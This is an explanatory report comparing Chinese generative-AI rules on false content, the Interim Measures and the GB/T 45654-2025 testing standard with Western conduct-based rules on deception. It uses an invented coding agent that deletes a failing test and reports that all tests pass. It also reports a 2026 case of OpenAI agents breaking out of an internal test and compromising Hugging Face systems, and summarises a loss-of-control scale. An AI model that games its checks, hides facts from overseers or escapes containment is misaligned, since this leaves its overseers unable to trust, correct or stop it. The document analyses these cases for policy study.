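# Chinese rules on AI: false content, loss of control and how they differ from Western rules on deception

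## How China makes AI rules, and how false content differs from deception

China regulates generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, mainly by placing duties on the companies and people who offer it to the public, whom the rules call providers. One of these duties concerns whether the content their systems produce is true and reliable. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding since 15 August 2023. The separate AI Safety Governance Framework, with versions dated 2024, 2025 and 2026, gives voluntary guidance on people using AI for harm and on AI systems escaping human control.

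Two bodies develop most of China's AI rules and standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of online content, has also become its lead regulator of generative AI. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, drafts AI safety standards and, under the CAC's guidance, the Framework.

Western regulators often address AI and untruth differently, through rules against deceptive conduct, which a company can break without publishing a false sentence. Whether a Chinese duty about accuracy guards against the same wrongs depends partly on the legal force of the document that imposes it, and partly on what "deception" means.

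### Which documents bind

| Instrument | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Binding |
| Departmental rule, such as the Interim Measures | One or more ministries or agencies, such as the CAC | Binding |
| Mandatory national standard (prefix GB) | Ministries together with the Standardization Administration of China | Binding |
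| Recommended national standard (prefix GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China; TC260 drafts those on AI safety | Voluntary on paper |
| Guidance, such as the Framework | TC260 | Voluntary |

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the statute on how Chinese state bodies make law, sets out the upper ranks of legal rules. A ministry's departmental rules must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. A ministry may not add to anyone's obligations, reduce anyone's rights or expand its own powers without a basis in one of these. When a matter falls under several departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a joint rule.

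The CAC issued the Interim Measures jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries of education and public security. The opening article cites national laws as their basis, including one on promoting scientific and technological progress. This route is faster than passing a law through the national legislature, which can take several years. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and issued the final text on 13 July.

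The CAC can make rules quickly, but those rules have a low legal rank. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, place them well below national laws and State Council regulations, yet describe them as binding and as the main tools agencies use to set and enforce duties. The paper is about filing, which means registering an algorithm or model with the CAC, with a safety assessment, before certain public services open. A company that fails to file may be unable to launch its service. It may also have its app removed from the stores or be fined, and in extreme cases the people responsible face criminal liability.

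The legal status of standards is less clear. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017) requires companies to follow mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended ones. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, an overview from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports 2,111 mandatory and 36,877 recommended national standards at the end of 2019. China's 2025 standard on the safety of generative AI services is a recommended one, so a provider could in theory ignore it.

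In practice it could not do so for long. Pi and colleagues call the 2025 standard a de facto benchmark for the filing of large models. An early draft shows how a voluntary text can take on this role. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), since replaced by later versions, told providers to assess their service against every clause before applying for filing and to submit the results with the application. The office that decides on the filing can therefore use the standard as a checklist. Pi and colleagues also describe rounds of consultation and testing between model developers and local CAC offices, a procedure for which they found no explicit legal basis. The table above therefore understates what a Chinese provider has to do.

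Guidance has the least legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than binding legislation, yet carry no penalty for organisations that ignore it. China's Framework fits that description. But guidance can later become mandatory. Chinese authorities issued a voluntary guideline on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023 and published a draft mandatory standard on the same subject thirteen months later.

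### Three sets of rules and no general law

The Interim Measures are the third in a series. The first binding rules, in 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, which rank content and push it to users. They introduced the duty to file and gave users a right to switch recommendations off. In 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", a neutral term for what English speakers often call deepfakes, extended the duty to file to AI-generated images, video and voices. The Interim Measures then added large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each time, regulators addressed one application of the technology by extending existing regulatory tools. By November 2025 the CAC's register listed 5,822 algorithms, and Pi and colleagues calculate that about two thirds of them were generative AI services.

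China still had no general AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report on the government's plans for one. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, had said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with narrower legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. The State Council's agenda for the year included the same aim, according to MLex's May summary, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

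These statements deserve some caution because the State Council had already put an AI law into its legislative plan in June 2023, and neither Wang's promise nor the 2026 agenda gave a date for adoption. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. Its step on AI that day was to ratify an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

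### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. English readers usually associate safety with accidents and unforeseen faults, and security with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The TC260 committee's own English title for its 2023 draft began "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology changed "security" to "safety", and explained in a footnote that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. Both titles are still in use, and a newcomer could easily take them for two documents.

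The difference also appears in the body of the draft, which lists 31 *anquan* risks in training data and generated content. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, would be familiar to AI safety researchers anywhere. Others reflect China's censorship, and the draft includes guidelines on how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history. When a Chinese official speaks of "AI safety", the phrase may therefore refer to bad medical advice from a chatbot, the theft of a model by a hacker or a forbidden remark about a political leader, and only the context shows which.

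### Error, falsehood and deception

A comparison with Western law needs finer distinctions than true and false. Four small cases, all invented, bring them out.

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot when a museum closes. The chatbot says six o'clock, a time taken from an old web page, but the museum closes at five. This is an honest error, because no person or part of the system aimed to mislead the visitor. Engineers call untrue or made-up output like this a hallucination, a term that does not imply any intent to deceive.

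If a dam is sound, the sentence "The dam above the town has burst" is false whether a prankster typed it, a chatbot wrote it at the prankster's request, or a chatbot produced it without being prompted. The Chinese legal category of false information likewise applies to the content, whoever or whatever produced it. The statement about the museum's closing time was also false, but calling it false doesn't explain how it came about.

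In the third case, a customer asks a savings app's chatbot whether a fund is safe. The chatbot truthfully replies that the fund has grown in each of the past ten years, but leaves out that the fund stopped paying withdrawals last week. The customer is badly misled, although the reply contains no false statement.

The last case involves only engineers and a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The engineers tell the agent to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent deletes the one test that keeps failing and reports that all the tests in the folder now pass. The report is accurate, but it hides the deletion from the people overseeing the agent, who needed to know about it.

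Under a content-based rule, an official checks what a person or system produced against the facts or a list of what the state forbids. The museum answer and the burst dam would both fail, while the savings app and the coding agent would probably pass. Under a conduct-based rule, the official checks whether a person or system acted towards another in a way that tended to produce a false belief. Such a rule would cover the savings app. It would cover the coding agent only if it applied to what an AI system does to its own overseers, and a rule written to protect consumers may well not.

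The TC260 draft is a clear example of a content-based rule. It says generated content "shall not contain erroneous content" and must agree with "scientific common sense and mainstream perception". The museum answer breaks that clause. The savings app might break it too, because the clause also requires content to respond accurately to the intent of the user's question, and a customer who asks whether a fund is safe surely wants to hear about frozen withdrawals. An assessor could stretch the wording to cover this, although it reads more naturally as a requirement that answers be relevant. The clause does not quite protect truth, because its reference to mainstream perception, taken literally, would fail an answer that is true but unorthodox.

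### Outcome, effort and intent

Rules also differ in what counts as a breach. Suppose the museum's visitor complains about the wrong closing time. If the provider owes a duty of result, the error is itself a breach, however careful the provider was. If it owes a duty of effort, the regulator has to consider whether it took steps such as updating its data, testing its answers or giving users a way to report mistakes. If the rule requires intent to deceive, there is no breach, because nobody meant to mislead the visitor.

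Whether a rule judges content or conduct doesn't determine whether it depends on intent or outcome. A ban on knowingly spreading false information, for example, judges content but depends on intent. Lawmakers can also write a ban on misleading customers, which judges conduct, so that the effect on the customer is enough. A bank could then break the rule with a careless brochure that misled its clients.

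No provider of a large language model can promise that every answer will be right, so a strict duty of result would immediately put the whole industry in breach, and officials would have to choose which companies to pursue. A company can, however, meet a duty of effort. A rule based on the model's own intent would raise a harder problem, because people disagree about whether a model has intentions or what evidence would show them. Regulators can avoid that dispute by considering the provider's intent, or only behaviour and its effects.

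### Loss of control and misuse

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. The system does what its user wants, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand convincing letters from a fake tax office.

Loss of control, in its broad sense, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers disagree about how serious the situation must be before the term applies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, compares existing definitions. Some concern a loss of reliable direction or oversight, and some of these include failures that already happen. Others reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control, or for systems far more advanced than today's.

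The researchers then reviewed 130 works, drew out twelve scenarios and sorted them by severity (how many people suffer harm, and how much) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). This produced a scale with three bands. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience too slight to count as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The scale helps distinguish a faulty agent from a catastrophe, but its lowest boundary follows a US government threshold for national-level risks, so it does not apply neatly to a Chinese document.

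Deception and loss of control overlap, but each can occur without the other. Apollo Research counts plain malfunctions among the possible triggers of loss of control, so a system can run out of control while hiding nothing. The coding agent hid something from engineers who could still have switched it off but did not know there was anything to correct. An accuracy duty towards the public would not have helped them, because the agent worked inside the company, while the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public. Every word of the agent's report to its overseers was also true.

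## The 2023 Interim Measures: what providers owe on accuracy

The CAC's April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text of July, now in force, requires providers to take effective measures to make that content more accurate and reliable. The duty changed from one of result to one of effort, so the museum chatbot's wrong closing time would no longer be a breach in itself.

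The drafters changed almost every article that bears on accuracy between the draft and the final version. Cai Peng, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, compared the Chinese originals. Readers who don't know Chinese can compare the translations in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, which are titled *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

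| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate; providers take measures to prevent false information (Art. 4(4)) | Providers take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4(5)) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve data in the same four respects (Art. 7) |
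| Banned content | List includes "false information" (Art. 4(1)) | List includes "false and harmful information", within what laws and administrative regulations prohibit (Art. 4(1)) |
| Responsibility for output | As producer of the generated content (Art. 5) | As producer of online information content, "in accordance with law" (Art. 9) |
| After a bad output | Filter any content that breaches the Measures; prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop, remove, retrain and report; illegal content only, no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
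| Assessment and filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Penalties where other laws have none | Warning, public criticism, correction order; then suspension or termination and a fine (Art. 20) | Warning, public criticism, correction order; then suspension (Art. 21) |

### From a guarantee to effective measures

Article 4(4) of the April draft required generated content to be "true and accurate" and required providers to take measures to prevent false information. The first requirement was a duty of result, and the second was a duty of effort. In July the drafters dropped the duty of result and added a new clause, Article 4(5), that requires only effort. Providers must now take "effective measures" to make their services more transparent and the content they generate more accurate and reliable.

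In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the legal researchers Sun and Zeng describe this as a shift from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations. By "conduct" they mean the provider's precautions, not whether it misleads a customer. Article 4(5) is still a content-based rule, because the precautions it requires are about the quality of the answers.

Among smaller changes, the final text dropped "true" from the clause on generated content and added "reliable". It also ties the steps providers must take to the type of service, so officials can expect more of a medical chatbot than of a program that writes poems. The draft made no such allowance, though some content, such as a picture of a dragon, is neither true nor false. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, raised this problem in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI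 Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the draft. He wrote that a requirement of truth made sense for language models but not for AI-generated images.

It is unclear how strictly to read the word "effective" in Article 4(5). On a strict reading, it restores part of the duty of result, because a company whose chatbot got the museum's hours wrong week after week would struggle to call its measures effective. On a lenient reading, a reasonable programme of testing and correction is enough, whatever the error rate. The article gives no figure to decide between them, though a national standard has since set pass marks for some of the content duties.

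The drafters rewrote the rule on training data in the same way. Draft Article 7 required providers to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Final Article 7 keeps all four qualities but requires only effective measures to increase them. Developers train large models on huge quantities of text from the open internet, and Sun and Zeng consider it practically impossible to guarantee that this text is true.

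Even true training data would not guarantee true answers. The web page with the museum's old closing time was correct when somebody wrote it, and a model can also combine correct statements into an incorrect one. Article 7 can reduce errors that come from training data, but a provider that complied with it fully would still need other measures to meet Article 4(5).

### Why the CAC gave up the guarantee

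Critics of the draft mainly objected that no provider could comply with it. Kimball Chen, another DigiChina contributor, explained that developers train models to identify patterns, and that the models produce text from those patterns without an inherent grasp of truth or falsehood. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Zou (2023) wrote in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that hallucination seemed unavoidable at the time and that too much emphasis on truth could impose onerous duties. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2023) called the requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots.

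Chen's second objection matters more for the difference between falsehood and deception. The draft did not define truth or make clear whether an answer had to be complete to be true. Chen pointed out that a partial answer can do at least as much damage as an entirely false one. The savings app's reply, for example, left out the frozen withdrawals, but a provider could have argued that it fully met the draft's requirement.

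The data rule drew separate criticism. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also writing for DigiChina, thought Chinese teams would most likely struggle to assemble datasets as large as those of their foreign competitors. Toner considered it less likely that the rule would push them to build better filtering tools and so give them an advantage later, though this was about the best case anyone in the forum made for the strict wording. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) reports that industry representatives and lawyers in China doubted that a provider could ensure the authenticity of its data when developers rely on open internet material and synthetic (software-generated) data.

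Cai and Zhu (2023) state in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the drafters relaxed the truth requirements in response to criticism. Sun and Zeng say more cautiously that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, from legal experts, and from research institutes with ties to the industry ministry.

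Pressure from inside the government is another possible explanation. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the ministries responsible for technology and industry were among the co-issuers of the final text. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute on China, points out that the draft came after the American export controls of October 2022 had complicated Chinese firms' access to advanced chips, and that its caution openly conflicted with the state's ambitions in AI. The explanations are compatible, since companies argued that the rule was unworkable and ministries with an interest in the industry's growth had reason to accept that argument.

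### Why falsehood alone does not break the stricter ban

Article 4(1) bars providers and users from generating certain content, including incitement to subvert state power, the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The draft also barred "false information" (虚假信息) without qualification, so the museum answer would have broken Article 4 twice.

The final text instead bans "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息), and the list ends with a reference to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. An official who wants to apply the ban to an untrue answer therefore has to show more than its falsity. The wrong closing time does very little harm, and probably no law forbids it. The invented report of a burst dam fits the ban much better, because such a false alarm could cause a whole town to evacuate. Even then, the official would need to name the law or regulation that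 prohibits it.

The Chinese phrase has no word for "and", so a reader could take it to cover information that is either false or harmful. The English version on the website of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), titled *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), has "false and harmful information and other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The closing words limit the ban under either reading. Laws and administrative regulations are the two highest ranks of Chinese legislation, so the CAC cannot add to this list simply by issuing another departmental rule.

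Where the ban does apply, it is stricter than the accuracy duty. The wording of Article 4(1) is "must not generate", with no reference to effective measures or the type of service, so on its face a provider breaches it by generating illegal content, whatever steps it took to prevent that. For content that is merely wrong, Article 4 requires only an effort to prevent errors. According to an account on Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, a court in Hangzhou later made the same distinction, applying stricter review duties to illegal content and, for ordinary inaccuracy, a duty of care that does not require providers to guarantee error-free answers.

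Unlike the draft, Article 4 also covers the use of generative AI, so the prankster who has a chatbot write the dam report breaks the ban along with the provider. But the penalty article covers only providers, so the prankster could be punished only under another law.

### Responsibility, correction, filing and penalties

Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". Chinese rules had usually held creators of content directly liable, while companies that carried it were liable only if they knew, or should have known, about the breach. A chatbot provider fits neither category well, since the user supplies the prompt and the provider supplies the model, but the Measures treat it as a creator.

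Duan and colleagues doubted that this was always fair, because users can find ways to make a service produce illegal content against the provider's wishes. Toner raised a related concern about companies that let other firms build products on their models through a programming interface. The draft would have made the model company responsible for everything, including problems caused by the other firm's app design. Toner wondered whether that provision would survive the consultation. The final text kept it but moved it to the definition of a provider in Article 22.

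The final Measures replaced the draft's new and undefined term, "producer of the content generated by the product", with "producers of online information content". Sun and Zeng explain that the replacement comes from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which already impose duties on such producers. Article 9 also requires a service agreement with registered users, but a provider cannot use that agreement to avoid its responsibility as producer. Sun and Zeng still find the extent of that responsibility unclear and expect it to become clearer only when the CAC investigates a company under the Measures.

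**Article 14** requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The draft covered any content that failed to meet the Measures' requirements. Truth was one of those requirements, so a provider would have had three months to prevent a repeat of each hallucination that a user reported. Duan and colleagues had objected that engineers often cannot identify what in a model caused a particular output, let alone remove it through training.

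The final text drops the deadline and replaces "content that does not conform" with "illegal content". It does not define the phrase, but Sun and Zeng think it probably means the content prohibited by Article 4(1). If so, an ordinary wrong answer no longer triggers the procedure. They go too far in saying that the final provision "merely" requires providers to stop, remove and report, since it keeps further training as a means of correction. The final version is tougher in one respect, because the draft did not require providers to report such content to the authorities.

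In a commentary for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Li Aijun compared Article 14 to a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows set steps. That reading is generous, because neither Article 14 nor the penalty article guarantees leniency, though a regulator may well be lenient with a provider that acts quickly.

Under the second half of Article 14, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with the service must take steps such as issuing a warning, limiting functions or suspending service. It must also keep records and report the matter. The draft would have required providers to suspend or cut off users for breaches of business ethics or "social virtue" as well, such as spam and online hype.

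**Article 17** requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The draft imposed both on every generative AI service offered to the public. Seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the assessment to services with these properties, and the final wording does so.

The limit may exclude fewer services than it appears to. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* suggests that regulators may look to services through which people express themselves or take part in activities, such as forums, chat rooms and short videos. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not obviously belong to that group. Yet eleven companies had reportedly completed filings by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect. Officials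 may read the phrase broadly, or companies may file as a precaution, as Sun and Zeng suspected some early filers did.

This article may matter more for accuracy than the duty in Article 4(5). A provider that needs a filing has to satisfy officials about its content before it launches, whereas Article 4(5) alone would usually come up only after someone complained.

Under Article 21, regulators must first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other legislation. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem within a set time. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. Article 21 contains no fine of its own, though the draft would have added one of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (less than US$15,000).

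Removing that fine probably made little difference to large companies, since a suspended service would cost them far more. The order of the enforcement steps matters more. Leaked personal data falls under a law with its own penalties, but an inaccurate answer about a museum doesn't clearly fall under any of the named laws. A provider that neglected only Article 4(5) would therefore most likely face a warning or a correction order first.

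### Which services count as public, and what happens before release

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. A bank that uses a language model only to summarise its own files, or a laboratory that has not released its model, therefore has no accuracy duty under the Measures.

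The English translation of the draft appeared to cover research and development on its own. Toner called that "ambitious and unusual", and noted that the remaining articles imposed duties only on providers. Sun and Zeng argued that the translation was misleading, because the Chinese sentence covered research and development only if it also involved a service to the public. The explicit exclusion in the final text settled the question. Cai and Zhu expected the exclusion to ease the burden on firms that use AI internally or are still testing a product.

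The Measures may not cover services sold only to businesses. According to *New Generative AI Measures in China*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, it is unclear whether "the public" means only consumers or also includes corporate customers. An expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account, which Sun and Zeng cite, supports excluding internal use and some supply between organisations. These services may still fall under the earlier rules on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms, which apply whoever the customer is.

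The Interim Measures impose some duties before launch. Article 7 covers training data, Article 8 covers the people who label those data, and Article 17 requires the security assessment. But these duties apply to a company only as a provider of services to the public. A developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house has none of them, however the model behaves.

An accident in the United States in July 2026 illustrates the gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, in an internal test of their hacking abilities, found a way to communicate with one another and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If a Chinese developer had run the same test on an unreleased model, the Interim Measures would not have required it to check beforehand whether the agents could escape, or to have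 a way to stop them, though other laws might have punished the intrusion afterwards.

Even for a public service, the Article 14 duty to stop "generation" applies to illegal content, which is much narrower than a duty to shut down a system that is acting on its own. China is not alone in this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven.

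There was a reasonable case in 2023 for excluding models that nobody outside the laboratory could use. The CAC was mainly worried about chatbot output reaching millions of people, and the public would not see the output of these models. That reasoning does not cover risks that exist even when the public cannot use a model.

### Vagueness and censorship

A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) criticized the draft for not precisely defining "true and accurate" and other central terms. The final text lowered the standard but does not define accuracy or reliability either. Chen's question about incomplete answers therefore remains open. Still, "reliability" gives an official a better argument against the savings app than "true" did, because few customers would call advice reliable if it didn't mention frozen withdrawals.

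The new reference to transparency might also help the app's customer, but the Measures don't define the term, and they dropped a related provision from the draft. Draft Article 17 required providers to give regulators, on demand, information "that could influence users trust or choices". It covered facts about training data and algorithms, so it would not have revealed the frozen withdrawals. But it was the only provision in either version that based what a provider had to disclose on whether the information might influence a user's decision. Its replacement, Article 19, requires providers to explain their data and algorithms to inspectors and does not mention users' choices.

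The defence of the loose wording is that other documents would fill in the detail. Under Article 16, the ministries are to write rules or guidelines for different types and grades of service. TC260 had already published two lists of planned standards between May and July 2023, with 48 entries in all, three of them on generative AI. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since one definition of accuracy would hardly suit both a legal chatbot and a story generator. But a small company has to search several documents, some of them nominally voluntary, to learn what a single sentence of Article 4 requires.

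The other criticism is that the content rules mainly serve censorship. Teng (2023), reporting as the Measures took effect, described them as a weaker version of the draft that would keep China in the AI race while maintaining firm control of online content. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, had told DigiChina that blocking forbidden keywords would not work on generative AI, so the CAC was starting to push companies towards "political alignment", training their models to avoid answers that the authorities would reject. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University saw little new in the lists of banned content, which echoed earlier Chinese rules for other online services.

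MERICS argues that censorship is not the only driver, and gives AI-generated drug prescriptions and scams as examples of other harms that Chinese regulators want to prevent. The Measures partly support this, with provisions on discrimination, privacy and children's dependence on chatbots. Officials also had non-political reasons to want accurate answers. An official question-and-answer text on the Measures lists the spread of false information first among the problems caused by generative AI, ahead of violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias.

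The changes between April and July show where the CAC was willing to compromise. It dropped the requirements to guarantee true content and accurate data, the three-month deadline, and a vague ban on content that might disturb economic or social order. But it kept the political prohibitions and added new ones against endangering national security and interests, damaging the country's image and undermining social stability. Providers cannot guarantee that a model will never make a factual error or produce forbidden political content. The drafters accepted this technical limit as a reason to relax the accuracy rule but not the political ban, which providers breach if a model produces such content, however hard they tried to prevent it.

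## The national standard that turns the content duties into tests

A provider that needs a filing under Article 17 of the Interim Measures must assess the safety of its service before launch. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the method. It includes pass marks for the training data and the model's answers, most of which concern forbidden content. It has no pass mark for ordinary factual accuracy, for which it only requires providers to take technical measures.

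### Which text applies

TC260 and the agencies above it took eighteen months and four versions to produce the standard. The October 2023 draft led to a finished technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), dated 29 February 2024. Providers were to assess their services against it when they filed. A consultation draft of a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), followed in May. The consultation ended on 22 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), came out on 25 April 2025.

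The final text does not mention the 2024 document and so does not formally repeal it. But its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, so a company that files today would be unwise to rely on the older version. The drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to pass the tests themselves, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

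The main pass marks stayed the same through all four versions, but their status changed. In 2024 TC260 made the 90% pass rate for answers a requirement and the minimum of 2,000 test questions a recommendation, which could not affect the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 standard moves most of the figures into an annex "for reference" but keeps two in the main text, the 90% pass rate and a 5% limit on bad material in any data source. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), uses 应, "shall", for the pass rate. In a voluntary standard, "shall" marks what a provider has to do before it can claim to comply.

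Some of the other changes helped providers. The 2023 TC260 draft would have required them to file again after every important model update, but later versions require only a new in-house assessment. The 2024 document let a provider build on another company's model only if that model had a filing, and the 2025 standard dropped that condition. The 2025 standard is stricter in other ways, requiring providers to test in every language the service supports and to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

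Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the final text. Its accompanying note, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), questions how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Checking the training data

The procedure starts with the sources of the training data, which can be website domains, data suppliers or open-source datasets. Before collecting from a source, the provider must examine a random sample, and if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection the provider must sample again, and it may not train on material from a source that now exceeds 5%. Each language and each type of data must have several sources. A provider that uses foreign material must combine it "reasonably" with domestic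 material, but the standard does not define "reasonably".

"Illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means 29 of the 31 risks in the standard's first annex, leaving out inaccurate content and unreliable content. A website that gave the wrong closing time for every museum it listed would therefore pass this check.

The provider then filters all the remaining data and tests the result. For each type of data (text, images, audio or video), reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items. At least 96% must be clean, which allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. A second check uses keywords and classification models (software that sorts content into categories) on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be clean. The standard gives no reason for the higher threshold, though software probably misses things a person would notice.

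The rules on annotation, the labelling of examples from which a model learns, do cover accuracy. For "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, the provider's rules must guide annotators to produce data with the four qualities listed in Article 7 of the Interim Measures, including accuracy. Reviewers check a sample of every batch by hand. If they find inaccurate content, the annotators redo the batch, and if they find illegal or unhealthy content, the provider must discard the batch.

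The standard requires closer review of "safety" annotation, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. A reviewer must approve every item. The provider must also train and test its annotators, and no one may review an item they labeled.

### Testing the answers

For the model itself, the provider builds a library of keywords and several banks of questions, then draws random samples from the banks. The State Administration for Market Regulation gives these figures for the test materials and results:

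| Material | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | – | – |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in each check |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

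The 2024 document has the same sample sizes and pass marks, but it split the software check into a keyword check and a classification model check. The provider should update the keywords every week and the questions every month, since a harmless phrase may become politically sensitive within a month.

The questions that a model must refuse cover incitement, terrorism, pornography, discrimination and similar subjects. They also cover "false and harmful information", so the prankster's request for a report of a burst dam would fit well among them. The model may answer no more than 15 in a sample of 300 of these questions.

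A provider could easily pass that test by making its model refuse anything close to politics. The bank of questions that the model must answer is meant to prevent this. It must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age, occupation and health. Again the model may fail 15 out of 300 questions, here by refusing to answer them. But the test counts only refusals, and the standard doesn't define a refusal, so a model that answered a question about a famine by describing modern farming might well pass.

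Officials appear to have asked for at least ten times the written minimum number of questions in each bank. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the CAC wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them touching on political ideology, according to an extract in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

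Officials also test models themselves, asking about political topics and President Xi Jinping, among other subjects, according to a Financial Times investigation reported by Euronews (2024). One company told the newspaper that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork. Both accounts predate the 2025 standard and rest on what companies or unnamed people told reporters. If they are right, a provider can meet every figure in the table and still fail to get its filing.

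The written rules leave officials room for this. Under the 2024 document, the provider or a firm it hired judged each clause separately, and three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, signed the report. If the service failed some clauses, the overall conclusion was that it "partially" met the requirements. A provider could explain a failure by showing that another measure worked equally well or describing its plan to fix the problem. The 2025 standard is stricter on individual clauses, because a provider generally has to achieve every expected result under a clause to comply with it. But neither text specifies how many failures would make a provider lose its filing.

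### Where inaccuracy stands among the 31 risks

The annex sorts the risks into five groups. The numbers in the right-hand columns are minimums for each risk and come from the second annex, on test methods.

| Group | What it covers | Keywords | Test questions | Must-refuse questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" (8 risks) | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; other content banned by laws and administrative regulations | 200 | 50 | 20 |
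| Discrimination (9) | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, monopoly and unfair competition, other | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of others' rights (7) | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | None | 20 | None |
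| Failure to meet the needs of specific services (2) | Inaccurate content; unreliable content | None | 20 | None |

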